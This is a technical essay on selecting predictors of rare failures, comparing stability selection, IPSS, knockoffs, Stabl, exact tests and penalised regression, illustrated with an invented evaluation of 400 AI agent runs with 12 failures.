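For one null predictor and one record of runs, let θ be the probability that a random split of the record produces a double pick. The original assumptions limit the average of θ over repeated studies to (q/p)². The quadratic bound also needs the average of θ² to be at most (q/p)⁴, and the cubic bound needs the average of θ³ to be at most (q/p)⁶. The average of θ² is larger than the square of the average of θ unless θ is the same in every study. So if a null predictor's average θ is exactly (q/p)², any variation in θ between studies violates the quadratic bound's condition.

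Suppose q/p is 1/30, and a null has θ = 1/9 in one record in a hundred and θ = 0 in the rest. The average of θ is 1/900, as the original assumptions allow. The average of θ² is 1/8,100, which is 100 times the permitted 1/810,000.

With few failures, θ probably varies a lot from one record to another. A null indicator that happens to be present in 10 of the 12 failures will be a double pick in many splits of that record, but the same indicator might almost never be picked in another record. Having few failures can therefore violate the extra condition behind the IPSS bounds, though it does not by itself weaken the original bound.

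Melikechi and Miller say that the condition does not hold in general and that high correlation between real and null predictors tends to break it. They checked it on simulated data with correlations of 0.9 between neighbouring candidates, and found that only a small proportion of nulls violated it over the range of penalties that IPSS uses. They also report fewer violations for m = 2 and m = 3 than for m = 1. That cannot be true of the exact probabilities, since any null that breaks the condition for m = 1 must also break it for the higher powers. The reported violations probably fall because the events are too rare to show up in a simulation. With q/p = 1/100, the limit for m = 3 is one in a trillion.

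Direct counts of false positives are better evidence. Melikechi and Miller ran 48 experiments of 100 trials each, with 200 or 1,000 candidates, four correlation patterns (one taken from real gene measurements), and several base selectors. The quadratic version found more real predictors than every form of stability selection in all 48 experiments and kept closer to the target error. The cubic version did so in almost all of them. In one example data set with 150 observations, 200 candidates and 15 real predictors, the original, unimodal and r-concave criteria found 2, 2 and 3 real predictors, the quadratic version found 6, and the cubic version found 8. The cubic version also selected one null, matching the target of one false positive, while the others selected none.

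These comparisons give each method the same target error, but their actual errors can differ. Some of the gain comes from making more of the permitted errors, and an analyst could get part of it by setting a higher target for ordinary stability selection. In the illustrative data set, however, the quadratic version found twice as many real predictors as the r-concave criterion, and neither produced any false positives, which suggests that the extra errors don't explain all of the gain.

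### Yes/no outcomes and the colon data

The cubic version exceeded its target number of false positives among the eight experiments, out of 48, that used the logistic lasso on a yes/no outcome. This happened mainly when neighbouring candidates had correlations of 0.9 or when the candidates were real gene measurements. The excess was at most 2 false positives with 200 candidates and at most 4 with 1,000, which is small compared with the totals of at least 17 and at least 50, respectively, that cross-validation gave on the same data. But for a team with a target of 1, two extra false positives would triple the number of wasted investigations.

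Melikechi and Miller suggest that the logistic lasso has numerical problems at small penalties when candidates far outnumber observations, and that these problems distort the selection frequencies. To counter this, they give small penalties less weight in the average. The overshoot occurred even with the weights they recommend for logistic regression. With other weights and 1,000 candidates, the cubic version exceeded its target significantly, and the quadratic version did so by less at the most extreme weight.

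As in Shah and Samworth's logistic simulations, the two outcomes were about equally common. With 1,000 candidates, each trial had between 100 and 500 observations, so typically 50 to 250 had the rarer outcome. None of the experiments resembles a record with 12 failures in 400 runs. For such a record, the quadratic version looks safer, since it requires less of the extra condition and stayed closer to its target in the logistic experiments.

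The colon tissue data that Shah and Samworth analysed (62 samples and 1,908 genes) give a sense of the difference on real measurements. With a target of half a false positive, and a threshold of 0.75 for the three older criteria, Melikechi and Miller got these lists:

| Criterion | Genes selected |
|---|---|
| Original stability selection | 1 |
| Unimodal | 2 |
| r-concave | 7 |
| Quadratic IPSS | 11 |
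| Cubic IPSS | 16 |

Each list contains all the genes on the shorter ones. Nobody knows which of the 1,908 genes are associated with the tumours given the others, so the longer lists could contain more real predictors, more false ones, or both. Melikechi and Miller support their selections with a literature search that links all 16 genes to colon cancer. This is weak evidence, partly because the reference they give for nine of the genes is a paper about computer methods for selecting genes or classifying tumours, which may well have used the same data. A literature search also has no comparison group unless someone runs the same search for 16 genes chosen at random.

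### When the effects are not linear

The lasso selects candidates using a model in which their effects are linear and additive (on the log-odds scale for a yes/no outcome). *Nonparametric IPSS* (Melikechi, Dunson and Miller, 2024) replaces the lasso with any method that gives each candidate an importance score. On each half-sample, the procedure picks the candidates whose importance exceeds a cut-off, and it averages over cut-offs instead of penalties. The paper tests importance scores from two methods that combine decision trees. Gradient boosting builds each tree to correct the errors of the previous ones, and random forests average many trees grown separately.

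In one simulation with 500 observations, 500 candidates and between 5 and 15 real predictors, each real predictor raised the outcome when its value was near zero and had little effect at either extreme. At a target false discovery rate of 10%, IPSS with gradient boosting found 70% of the real predictors and IPSS with random forests found 40%. The other methods with error control, including IPSS with the lasso, found almost none. Across the study, IPSS with the lasso also failed to keep false positives at the target. An error bound therefore offers limited protection when the base selector uses a model that doesn't suit the data.

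It is unclear how much of this advantage would carry over to yes/no indicators. An indicator with only two values cannot have a curved effect, so tree methods could help only where indicators act in combination. For example, repeated commands might matter only in runs that also exceed a time limit. With 12 failures, perhaps only two or three would show any given combination.

### Knockoffs as negative controls

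Another approach gives each candidate an artificial rival. A knockoff is a copy of a candidate that keeps its correlations with the other candidates but has no link of its own to the outcome. If the lasso prefers the original to the copy, that is some evidence that the original is real. Barber and Candès (2015), in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs*, turned this idea into a procedure that controls the false discovery rate:

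1. Build a knockoff for each of the p candidates. The correlation between knockoff j and any other candidate k must equal the correlation between candidates j and k. The knockoff should otherwise differ from its own original as much as possible, because a near-duplicate makes a useless rival.
2. Run the lasso on all 2p columns, starting from a large penalty and lowering it. For each pair, record the penalty at which its first member enters. Call this number Wⱼ, and make it positive if the original entered first and negative if the knockoff did.
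3. Choose a threshold T for the Wⱼ, and report every candidate with Wⱼ ≥ T.

A real predictor tends to have a large positive W. For a null candidate, the original and its knockoff are equally likely to enter first, so W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of nulls with W at or below −t is therefore a good estimate of the number with W at or above t. An analyst cannot tell which candidates are null, but can count all the candidates with W at or below −t, and few real predictors will be among them.

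For a target false discovery rate α, the version with exact control sets

$$T=\min\left\{t>0:\ \frac{1+\#\{j:W_j\le -t\}}{\#\{j:W_j\ge t\}}\le\alpha\right\}$$

and selects nothing if no t qualifies. For instance, if 20 originals and one knockoff have entered by some penalty, the estimated false share is (1 + 1)/20 = 10%, and the method can report all 20 originals at α = 10%.

Barber and Candès proved that this rule controls the false discovery rate for any number of real predictors and any effect size. Their theorem covers continuous outcomes with normally distributed noise and requires more observations than candidates. A later version, model-X knockoffs, works with any type of outcome and with more candidates than observations, but the analyst must know the joint distribution of the candidates. For AI runs, a team would have to estimate how hundreds of indicators occur together, but it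 could use every run to do so because the estimate does not involve the outcome.

### Why knockoffs need at least ten selections

The 1 in the numerator has a drastic effect on short lists. The numerator can never be less than 1, so if the method selects R candidates, the rule requires

$$\frac1R\le\frac{1+\#\{j:W_j\le -T\}}{R}\le\alpha,\qquad\text{and hence}\qquad R\ge\frac1\alpha$$

At a 10% false discovery rate, the method selects either no candidates or at least ten. The minimum is five at a 20% rate and twenty at a 5% rate.

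Suppose the invented evaluation has six real predictors and the data are so clear that all six enter the lasso before any null or knockoff. To report anything at the 10% level, the method needs four more originals, which can only be nulls. Each of the next four nulls would have to enter before its knockoff, which happens with probability (1/2)⁴, or one in 16. The method therefore reports nothing in about 15 evaluations out of 16, despite the clear evidence for all six predictors. In the other one, it reports at least ten candidates, at least four of them false. The guarantee still holds, since the average false share is only about 3% when empty lists count as zero, but the method is of little use for finding six real predictors.

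Luo, Fithian and Lei (2022), in *Improving knockoffs with conditional calibration*, call this the threshold phenomenon. They simulated 200 small drug trials of five drugs each, with ten real effects among the 1,000 candidates. At a 20% false discovery rate, lasso-based knockoffs far outperformed the standard Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which uses separate significance tests. At 10%, 5% and 1%, the knockoffs lost this advantage and performed poorly. Ten real predictors are just enough at 10%, but only if the method finds all ten and no knockoff ranks among them.

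Barber and Candès also offer a version that removes the minimum by dropping the 1 from the numerator. However, this version controls the average of V/(R + 1/α), which guarantees little for short lists. At α = 10%, a procedure that always reported exactly one candidate, always a null, would have an average of 1/11, or about 9%, and so satisfy the guarantee. Barber and Candès say that the extra 1 is necessary, in theory and in practice, when there are very few discoveries.

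Luo and colleagues propose a better repair, called calibrated knockoffs. When the ordinary method selects nothing, it makes no errors and leaves its whole error allowance unused. The calibrated version uses that allowance for a separate fallback test on each unselected candidate. It always selects everything that ordinary knockoffs select, and sometimes more, with the same limit on the false discovery rate. In the drug simulation at the 5% level, ordinary knockoffs used almost none of the allowance, while the calibrated version could use about 99% of it. The implemented version needs a continuous outcome and at least twice as many observations as candidates. The invented evaluation, with 400 runs and 300 indicators, meets neither requirement. Luo and colleagues also describe an extension to model-X knockoffs, which would again require the joint distribution of the indicators.

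Model-X knockoffs are generated randomly, so two analysts with the same data can get different lists of predictors. Sun, Cai and Zhong (2025), in *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control*, give an example with 500 observations and 200 correlated candidates, 30 of them real predictors, in which the number selected varied substantially from one set of knockoffs to the next. A common remedy is to build many sets and average the evidence for each candidate, but this tends to miss more real predictors. Sun and colleagues instead average the candidates' importance scores, rank the candidates by the result, and select the top ones, keeping as many as a single run selects on average. This gave steadier and longer lists. Their asymptotic proof guarantees only that the false discovery rate approaches its target as the data grow, so it doesn't guarantee error control with a dozen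 failures.

Averaging over several sets of knockoffs also allows refinements that help with short lists. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) simulated nine real predictors, one fewer than the minimum list length of ten at a 10% target, and found that a calibration similar to that of Luo and colleagues raised the power of averaged knockoffs. *Choosing the nominal level post-hoc with knockoffs using e-values* (2025) discusses a general technique that can lengthen the list from averaged knockoffs, but with a single set it reduces to the ordinary procedure, and the minimum of ten still applies.

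### Stabl and its adaptive threshold

Hédou, Marić and colleagues (2024), in *Discovery of sparse, reliable omic biomarkers with Stabl*, combine artificial candidates with stability selection. They developed the method, Stabl, for medical studies that measure thousands of molecules in a small number of patients. It has four steps:

1. Create one artificial candidate for each recorded one, either by building a knockoff or by shuffling the recorded values at random among the observations.
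2. Run the lasso or another base selector on random halves of the data, with recorded and artificial candidates together, and compute every candidate's highest selection frequency over the range of penalties.
3. For each possible threshold t, estimate the share of false positives among the recorded candidates that reach it:

$$\text{FDP}_+(t)=\frac{1+\#\{\text{artificial candidates with frequency}\ge t\}}{\#\{\text{recorded candidates with frequency}\ge t\}}$$

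4. Use the threshold at which this estimate is lowest, and report the recorded candidates that reach it.

Stabl uses the same estimate as the knockoff rule. Knockoffs start from a fixed target such as 10% and select nothing if no selection meets it, whereas Stabl uses the frequency cutoff with the lowest estimate. Stabl therefore doesn't need to select at least ten predictors. If six real predictors have higher frequencies than all other candidates, recorded or artificial, the estimate for those six is 1/6, or 17%, and Stabl can report them.

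The method may also report some nulls. Half the time, the next candidate down is a recorded null rather than an artificial one. Including it lowers the estimate from 1/6 to 1/7, so the method reports it. The same may happen with the candidate after that. On average, the method reports about one null this way, even though all six real predictors ranked above every null. This is comparable to a target of E(V) = 1, except that the analyst did not choose that target.

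Giving up the fixed target also means that Stabl hardly ever returns an empty list. Suppose a record has 300 indicators, all null, that behave just like their 300 artificial counterparts, and no two frequencies are tied. The probability that the recorded indicators lead the artificial ones by at least two somewhere in the ranking is (300 × 299)/(301 × 302), or about 99%. At that point the estimate is below 1, so Stabl selects something. The lowest estimate will often be high in such cases, and anyone using the method should report it with the list, because a value such as 0.8 means the list may be mostly noise.

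Hédou and colleagues prove a modest guarantee, which is that the chance of the actual share of false discoveries being at least k times the estimate is at most 1/k. With an estimate of 17%, there could still be up to a one-in-three chance that half or more of the list is false. They also prove a sharper result, but it applies when the number of false discoveries, including artificial ones, is large, so it is of little use for a shortlist.

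Both results assume that the null and artificial candidates are all exchangeable. This is no more realistic for recorded features of AI runs than the similar assumption behind the original bound. Hédou and colleagues list the exchangeability assumption as a limitation and plan to relax it. Shuffling can also make the estimate too low. A null indicator may be picked often because it overlaps with a real predictor, but its shuffled version loses that overlap and is picked less. Knockoffs preserve the overlap if the analyst can build good ones.

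In simulations by Hédou and colleagues, Stabl's estimate of the false discovery rate at its chosen threshold was consistently higher than the true rate, which is the safer direction of error. Most of these simulations had 1,000 candidates, of which 10, 25 or 50 were real predictors, and between 50 and 1,000 observations. Stabl selected fewer candidates than the ordinary lasso and had a lower false discovery rate, with similar predictive accuracy. Choosing the threshold by predictive performance instead gave longer and more variable lists with more false discoveries. Hédou and colleagues note that Stabl can be too conservative, since it may stop once a few predictors are enough for good predictions.

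They then compared Stabl with stability selection at fixed thresholds of 30%, 50% and 80%. Of the three, 30% gave the shortest and most reliable lists with fewer than 75 observations, and 80% did so with more than 500. This makes sense because a half-sample of 30 observations contains so little information that the lasso will often miss a real predictor, so a threshold of 80% would exclude almost everything.

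The original and unimodal bounds apply only to thresholds above 50%, so they don't cover a threshold of 30%. The r-concave bound does, but its shape assumption is doubtful when failures are few. An analyst who uses a 30% threshold is therefore relying mainly on simulations, or on artificial candidates to estimate the errors.

The simulations that compared the fixed thresholds used continuous outcomes, which usually carry more information per observation than yes-or-no outcomes. A record of 400 runs with only 12 failures may therefore behave more like the smallest simulated data sets than its size suggests. If so, real predictors of failure could have selection frequencies well under 50%, where the original bound gives no guarantee.

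## How few failures are too few?

With very few failures, no method can separate a real predictor from hundreds of null ones. For a single yes/no indicator, an analyst can find the minimum number of failures needed by exact counting, before fitting any model.

### Counting the failures

Suppose that an indicator is present in 40 of the 400 runs, that only three runs failed, and that all three have the indicator. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a match at least this strong. It keeps both totals fixed, at 40 runs with the indicator and three failures, and treats every set of three runs as equally likely to be the failures. The share of sets in which all three have the indicator is (40 × 39 × 38)/(400 × 399 × 398), or about 0.0009. More generally, if K of the n runs have the indicator and k of the d failures are among them, the p-value is

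$$p=\sum_{x=k}^{\min(d,K)}\frac{\binom{K}{x}\binom{n-K}{d-x}}{\binom{n}{d}}$$

This is a one-sided p-value, which counts only an excess of failures among the runs with the indicator.

The Bonferroni correction divides 5% equally among the 300 tests, so a result passes only if its p-value is below about 0.00017. Three matches out of three don't pass, but four out of four do, with a p-value of about 0.00009.

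As failures accumulate, a smaller share of them has to match. These are the requirements for an indicator present in 40 of 400 runs:

| Failures | Failures that must have the indicator | Chance of this if the indicator accompanies half of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Cannot pass | 0% |
| 4 | 4 | 6% |
| 5 | 5 | 3% |
| 6 | 5 | 11% |
| 8 | 6 | 14% |
| 12 | 7 | 39% |
| 20 | 9 | 75% |
| 30 | 11 | 95% |

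(Five failures do worse than four because all five still have to match.)

In the last column, the indicator is present in a tenth of the runs but half of the failures, so runs with it fail nine times as often as runs without it. An analyst with twelve failures would still miss this very strong predictor about six times in ten. If runs with the indicator failed only three times as often, it would be present in a quarter of the failures, and the chance of detecting it would be about 1% with twelve failures and 11% with thirty.

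Collecting more successful runs helps little. If the team adds 3,600 successes and the indicator is still present in a tenth of all runs, the p-value for finding it in six of the twelve failures rises slightly, from 0.0004 to 0.0005. With d failures among n runs, the precision of a comparison between failures and successes depends roughly on 1/d + 1/(n − d). By this measure, 12 failures and 388 successes give about the same precision as 47 runs split evenly between the two outcomes. No number of extra successes can raise that figure above 48, four times the number of failures.

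### Adjusting the limit for small counts

The Bonferroni correction spends part of the 5% on indicators that could never pass. With three failures, for instance, an indicator present in more than 22 of the 400 runs cannot get below 0.00017 however the failures fall. *Statistically Significant Pattern Mining with Ordinal Utility* (2020) describes a remedy due to the statistician Robert Tarone. The analyst computes the smallest p-value that each indicator could possibly reach, and then chooses the largest limit σ for which

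$$\sigma\times(\text{number of indicators that could reach } p\le\sigma)\le 0.05$$

If 250 of the 300 indicators are present in more than 40 runs or in only one, none of them can reach a p-value of 0.001 with three failures. Excluding them leaves 50 indicators to share the 5%, which raises the limit for each to 0.001, and the three-out-of-three match now passes. The exclusion is legitimate because it depends only on the totals, not on which runs failed. *Multiple Test Functions and Adjusted p-Values for Test Statistics with Discrete Distributions* (2014) points out that an analyst could even exclude indicators before collecting the data.

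The gain over Bonferroni is largest in small samples. *Familywise Error Rate Controlling Procedures for Discrete Data* (2017) reports simulations with ten exact tests, two of them null. At the smallest sample size, N = 25, the chance of at least one real discovery was 15% with Bonferroni, 20% with Tarone's method and 31% with the paper's modified Bonferroni rule. At N = 150, the chance was at least 98% with all three methods.

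Bonferroni is also stricter than necessary when indicators overlap. The minP test, which *Optimal exact tests for multiple binary endpoints* (2016) discusses, accounts for this overlap. An analyst reassigns the failure labels to random runs many times and records the smallest of the 300 p-values after each shuffle. If at most 5% of shuffles produce a value at least as small as the smallest one in the real record, chance is an unlikely explanation for it. Shuffling the labels preserves the overlap between indicators, so the p-value limit is more lenient when many indicators are near-duplicates.

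An analyst who wants a shortlist might prefer to control the false discovery rate with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most kα/m, and selects the first k indicators. With 300 indicators and a target α of 10%, the limit is 0.00033 for a list of one and 0.00067 for a list of two. An indicator with six matches among twelve failures has a p-value of 0.0004, so it would not be selected on its own, but two such indicators would be selected together. The procedure can therefore produce a list of one or two, whereas knockoffs need at least ten selections at this target.

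Such a pair could appear if one event was recorded under two names, and both entries would then reflect the same coincidence. The procedure's guarantee holds for independent tests and for some forms of positive dependence. A version by Benjamini and Yekutieli allows any dependence, but for 300 tests it makes every limit about six times smaller.

An analyst can't use any of these corrections to tell which of several overlapping indicators matters, so the resulting list can contain many false findings. Courtois, Tubert-Bitter and Ahmed (2021) show this in *New adaptive lasso approaches for variable selection in automated pharmacovigilance signal detection*. They took 500 of the drugs named in 100,000 French reports of suspected side effects and simulated which reports involved a given side effect. They then applied exact tests with the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction at 5%. When no drug had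 a real effect, the tests' false discovery rate was at most 1%, compared with 12 to 31% for the cross-validated lasso. When 20 commonly reported drugs had strong effects, the exact tests' rate rose as high as 62%. Patients often take several drugs together, so a harmless drug can be associated with a side effect that another drug caused.

### What halving the record does

Stability selection with the lasso adjusts for overlap, but each half-sample holds on average only six of the twelve failures, and about 7% of half-samples hold three or fewer. The other half of the pair holds the remaining failures, so about one pair in seven splits 9 to 3 or worse.

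With four failures, about one half-sample in sixteen contains none, so the lasso can't select any indicators from it. With three failures, about one in eight contains none. Even an indicator that the lasso selected from every half-sample with a failure would then have an average selection frequency of 88%, just short of a threshold of 90%.

A simplified example shows how much halving the sample weakens detection compared with the exact test. Suppose each of the 300 indicators is present in about 40 runs, and the base selector picks the ten that accompany the most failures. In a half-sample with six failures, about four null indicators will accompany three or more failures by chance, and more than thirty will accompany two or more. A real predictor therefore needs to accompany about three failures in the half-sample to be sure of being selected. The table gives the share of half-samples in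 which it accompanies at least three, first for purely random halves and then for stratified halves, which contain exactly six failures each.

| Matches among the 12 failures | Random halves | Stratified halves |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 78% | 88% |
| 8 | 86% | 97% |
| 9 | 91% | 100% |

At τ = 0.9, stability selection needs about nine matches to pick out a real predictor with random halves, and eight with stratified halves. The exact test with Bonferroni needs seven, even though its error limit is stricter. It keeps the chance of any false positive to at most 5%, while stability selection with q = 10 only limits the average number of false positives to 0.42. The exact test is therefore better for finding one strong indicator that overlaps little with the others.

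Stratified halves are worth using, and the error bound still holds as an average over repeated records with exactly 12 failures. *Extensions of stability selection using subsamples of observations and covariates* (2014) makes the usual assumption that all observations are independent draws from a single distribution. Fixing the number of failures in each half departs from that assumption. The pairing argument still works if the analyst treats the failures as independent draws from all possible failures, and the successes as independent draws from all possible successes. Each half then contains 6 failure draws and 194 success draws, and no draw appears in both halves.

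With an odd number of failures, such as thirteen split into six and seven, the original bound still holds as long as its two assumptions hold at both sizes. However, stratifying does not help make null predictors exchangeable, so that assumption is as doubtful as before.

Balancing the subsamples, so that each has as many failures as successes, can leave almost no candidates selected when failures are rare. Ren (2014), in *Robust feature selection with penalized regression in imbalanced high dimensional data*, tested this in simulations with 360 observations and progressively fewer failures, down to 20. With ordinary subsamples and settings that allowed about two false positives, the number of false positives stayed stable as failures became scarcer, but the method found fewer real predictors. With balanced subsamples, hardly any candidate was selected in 60% of the subsamples once successes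 outnumbered failures by more than five to one. Each balanced subsample contains a small and different set of successes, so the selected candidates vary too much. Ren concluded that the threshold would have to go below one half, where the original bound does not apply.

Courtois and colleagues also tested a lasso method that draws cases more often than controls. When there were no real predictors, its false discovery rate was 6% with about 12,000 cases and 18% with about 250. Balanced samples can still be useful for ranking predictors. *Stable variable ranking and selection in regularized logistic regression* combines coefficient ranks from many balanced samples and reports very few false discoveries, but the stability selection bound does not cover that method.

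Small half-samples also favour very rare indicators. Software rescales indicators to equal variance, so the first indicator to enter the lasso has the largest excess of failures over the number expected by chance, divided by the indicator's standard deviation. In a half-sample of 200 runs with six failures, an indicator present in 20 runs, four of which failed, scores (4 − 0.6)/0.3 = 11.3. An indicator present in only one run, which happened to fail, scores (1 − 0.03)/0.07, or almost 14, so it enters first.

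Stability selection gives some protection here. That one run is in only one half of each pair, so the indicator's selection frequency cannot exceed 50%. An indicator present in only two runs, both failures, could reach about 75%. Such indicators also use up some of the q picks. A team could avoid the problem by removing indicators present in fewer than, say, four runs before the screen starts, without looking at the outcomes.

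### Separation and Firth's penalty

Low counts also make it hard to estimate how strongly an indicator is associated with failure. With one yes/no indicator, logistic regression depends on four counts: the failures and successes among runs with the indicator, and the same among runs without it. A zero in any of them causes separation. In the example with four failures, the indicator is present in all four and in 36 successes. No run without it failed, so the estimated odds ratio is infinite.

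A penalty devised by the statistician David Firth keeps the estimate finite. Instead of the log-likelihood ℓ(β) alone, the analyst maximises

$$\ell(\beta)+\tfrac12\log\det I(\beta)$$

where I(β) is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how precisely the data determine the coefficients. The added term is largest when every predicted probability is one half, so it pulls the coefficients towards zero. For a single yes/no indicator, the result is the same as adding half a run to each of the four counts. The odds ratio in the example becomes (4.5/36.5)/(0.5/360.5), or about 89.

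That number is finite but unstable, because its denominator depends on half a failure that was added rather than observed. Adding a quarter of a run to each count instead would nearly double the estimate, to 169. It would be safer to report the four counts alongside any such estimate.

Firth's penalty suits models with a handful of indicators. In effect, it adds half a failure and half a success to the data for every coefficient in the model, including the intercept, so a model with all 300 indicators would be fitted to about 150 invented failures and twelve real ones. The penalty also doesn't set any coefficient to exactly zero, so an analyst who wants a shortlist has to add a selection rule, such as a limit on the p-values.

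### Simulations that tested selection

Hofner and colleagues simulated logistic models with 50, 100 or 500 observations, 100 to 1,000 candidates, and two, three or eight real predictors. They applied stability selection with boosting to 50 data sets for each combination of settings. With 50 observations, the method found very few of the real predictors, which they consider natural because it fits models to half-samples, here of only 25 observations. It found a larger share when there were more observations, and a smaller share when there were more real predictors or when neighbouring candidates were highly correlated. The number of false positives stayed constant or rose slightly with more observations.

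Their two outcomes were about equally common, so 50 observations contained roughly 25 of each. By the rough measure above, the invented evaluation is equivalent to about 47 evenly split runs, close to their smallest setting. A team with twelve failures should therefore expect stability selection to return a short list, quite possibly an empty one, even if several indicators are real.

Fisher's formula gives the same p-value when d and K are swapped, so a rare indicator is as hard to assess as a rare failure. *Penalized logistic regression with low prevalence exposures beyond high dimensional settings* (Doerken, Avalos and colleagues, 2019) studied rare predictors when cases are plentiful. Its simulation, modelled on a study of prescription drugs and road accidents, used 100 data sets, each with 5,000 cases, 5,000 controls and 50 yes/no risk factors, of which five had a real effect. The prevalence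 of the risk factors ranged from 3% down to 0.005%, or one person in 20,000.

The cross-validated lasso selected between 24 and 36% of the irrelevant factors, depending on how rare they were. Firth's penalty, combined with a rule that repeatedly removed the factor with the highest p-value until all were below 0.157, selected between 0 and 11%. This is how often each method selected the real factors:

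| Share of people with the factor | Lasso | Firth's penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.6% | 86% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 52% | 36% |
| 0.02% | 32% | 0% |
| 0.005% | 17% | 0% |

The lasso's choices among the rarest factors carried no information, despite its apparently better results there, because it selected irrelevant factors of similar rarity at least as often as relevant ones (35% of irrelevant factors with a prevalence between 0.02 and 0.06%, and 24% of those between 0.006 and 0.016%). A factor with a prevalence of 0.02% appears in only about two of the 10,000 records, which is almost no data to learn from. The likely cause of the lasso's false positives is cross-validation, which tends to choose too small a penalty. Rarity does not explain them, since the lasso selected common irrelevant factors just as often.

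Pavlou and colleagues worked with fewer than ten events per variable. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten, which would mean 3,000 failures for 300 indicators. Pavlou and colleagues note that the rule came from research on standard errors and that other researchers have challenged its use even for prediction. The rule also can't be used to estimate how many null predictors a search will select.

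One of their simulations had about 21 events, or three per candidate variable, and only one of the seven candidates was a real predictor, with a strong effect. Every penalised method that selects variables found it in every data set, but the elastic net typically kept two null candidates as well. Another simulation had about 30 events and 15 candidates, five of which were real predictors of varying strength. The elastic net typically kept ten candidates, so at least five of those were false. Twenty or thirty events can therefore be enough to find a strong predictor among a few candidates, but these simulations provide little evidence on finding one among 300.

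### Simulations that tested prediction

Pavlou and colleagues rated the same elastic net among the best methods for prediction in that setting, even though its typical model included at least five null predictors.

Their analysis of real patients shows that models with different lists of predictors can predict equally well. They modelled the risk of blood clots in 2,082 people with a heart muscle disease, 75 of whom had a clot, and tested the models on 2,739 patients from other centres. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient with a clot than to a random patient without one. The elastic net kept all 15 predictors and a Bayesian form of the lasso kept eight, but both had an AUC of 0.723. In their simulations, Firth's penalty, which had a low rate of false selections in the accident study, predicted slightly better than ordinary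 logistic regression but worse than the other penalties.

Some studies with few events cannot show how often a method selects predictors that have no real effect. In *Comparison of Penalized Cox Regression Methods in Low-Dimensional Data with Few-Events*, Rafati, Baneshi and colleagues (2019) used Cox regression, which models the time until an event, to analyse 252 dialysis patients, 35 of whom died. With 17 coefficients, they had about two events per variable. They also simulated data with two and five events per variable, and they recommend the lasso because it predicted best. But all 17 simulated predictors had real effects, so no method could make a false selection.

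Having more events does not guarantee a stable list either. *Investigating the instability of variable selection in Lasso-penalized Cox proportional hazards models* (Dobies and Huscher, 2026) used records of people aged 70 and over in Berlin, with 20 predictors suggested by medical knowledge. One analysis covered 218 deaths among 882 people, and the other 178 deaths or cardiovascular events among 638 people. That is roughly nine to eleven events per predictor, compared with 0.04 in the invented evaluation.

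They ran the lasso 500 times on each data set with ten-fold cross-validation, changing only the random seed that divides people into folds. The number of selected predictors ranged from 13 to 20 in the first analysis and from 3 to 16 in the second. In the second, models with three and sixteen predictors had almost the same concordance index (the equivalent of the AUC for survival data), at 0.685 and 0.694. They computed this on the same people they used to fit the models, which favors the larger model. With some seeds, the lasso dropped even the biomarker with the largest typical coefficient.

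Nobody knows which of the 20 predictors are null, so the study measures instability and cannot count false positives. Using more folds helped somewhat. In the second analysis, the standard deviation of the number selected fell from 5.3 predictors with three folds to 3.7 with fifteen, and the elastic net brought no clear improvement. Fixing q, as stability selection does, removes this source of variation because the lasso then needs no cross-validation to choose its penalty.

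## Why can a frequently selected predictor still be a false lead?

A list that barely changes from one half-sample to the next can still include null predictors and leave out real ones. Resampling changes which runs the lasso uses but not the predictors, so any overlap between predictors persists in every half-sample. That overlap can make the lasso select a real predictor less often or a null predictor more often.

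### Near-duplicates split the selections

Suppose that getting stuck in a loop really is associated with failure, and that a team records it both as "same command three times in a row" and as "same error message three times in a row". The lasso tends to keep only one of two such indicators, and which one it keeps can change from one half-sample to the next. Even if it picks one of them every time, each may be selected in only 50% of the half-samples, which is too low for any threshold that the original bound covers.

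*Cluster Stability Selection* (Faletto and Bien, 2022) proves, for a simple case with a continuous outcome, that a weaker predictor can be selected more often than stronger ones. A hidden variable affects the outcome, and the analyst has two near-copies of it, each with a little random error. A third candidate has a slightly weaker effect and no copies. If the base selector picks the first two candidates to enter the lasso, the third candidate's average selection frequency approaches 100% as the data grow, while each copy's approaches 50%. In the paper's simulation of 200 observations, with ten copies of a hidden variable, ten weaker real predictors and 80 candidates unrelated to the outcome, many of the weaker predictors were selected more often than the copies, although any one copy would have predicted the outcome better.

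The 50% is an average over repeated studies. In a single record, one copy usually fits the outcome slightly better than the other, and this advantage carries over to many of the half-samples. A rough calculation for large records suggests that a copy's selection frequency is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%. One of the two would then pass the threshold of τ = 0.9 in about one record in five, and the procedure would miss both in the other four.

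### A null predictor that overlaps with several real ones

Now suppose that 30 of the 400 runs in the invented evaluation repeated a command and another 30 had a tool crash. Six runs in each group failed, and no other runs did. A third indicator is running past the time limit, which happened in 27 runs of each group and in 10 other runs. Ten of the 12 failures were among these slow runs. Assume that this indicator is null, meaning that slow runs are no more likely to fail than other runs with the same crashes and repetitions.

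By chance, about 2 failures should coincide with the time-limit indicator, so its excess is 8, compared with 5 for each real predictor. Dividing by the standard deviations, as the software does, gives the indicator a score of 22 and each real predictor a score of 19. The indicator therefore enters the lasso first, although it is a null predictor, and it will often score highly in half-samples too.

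Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, worked out when the lasso can avoid this mistake. Put all candidates on the same scale and use linear regression to predict a null candidate from the real predictors. Keep the sign of each coefficient if that real predictor raises the outcome, and reverse it if the predictor lowers the outcome. Then add up the results. The irrepresentable condition requires the total to lie between −1 and 1 for every null predictor. In symbols, for null predictor k,

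$$\left|\Sigma_{kS}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,\operatorname{sign}(\beta_S)\right|<1$$

where S is the set of real predictors, Σ_SS holds the correlations among them, Σ_kS holds their correlations with k, and sign(β_S) is a list of +1s and −1s giving the directions of their effects. For the time-limit indicator, the two coefficients are about 0.63 each. Their total is 1.25, so the condition fails. (The theorem is for linear models with a continuous outcome, so it is only a guide here.)

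Zhao and Yu's own example has two independent real predictors and a null one built from them:

$$x_3=\tfrac23x_1+\tfrac23x_2+\tfrac13\times\text{noise}$$

If x₁ and x₂ both raise the outcome, the total is 4/3 and the condition fails. With 1,000 observations and effects of 2 and 3, the lasso selected x₃ first and never dropped it as the penalty fell. If x₁ lowers the outcome while x₂ raises it, the total is 0 and the condition holds. With effects of −2 and 3 instead, a suitable penalty kept x₃ out of the model.

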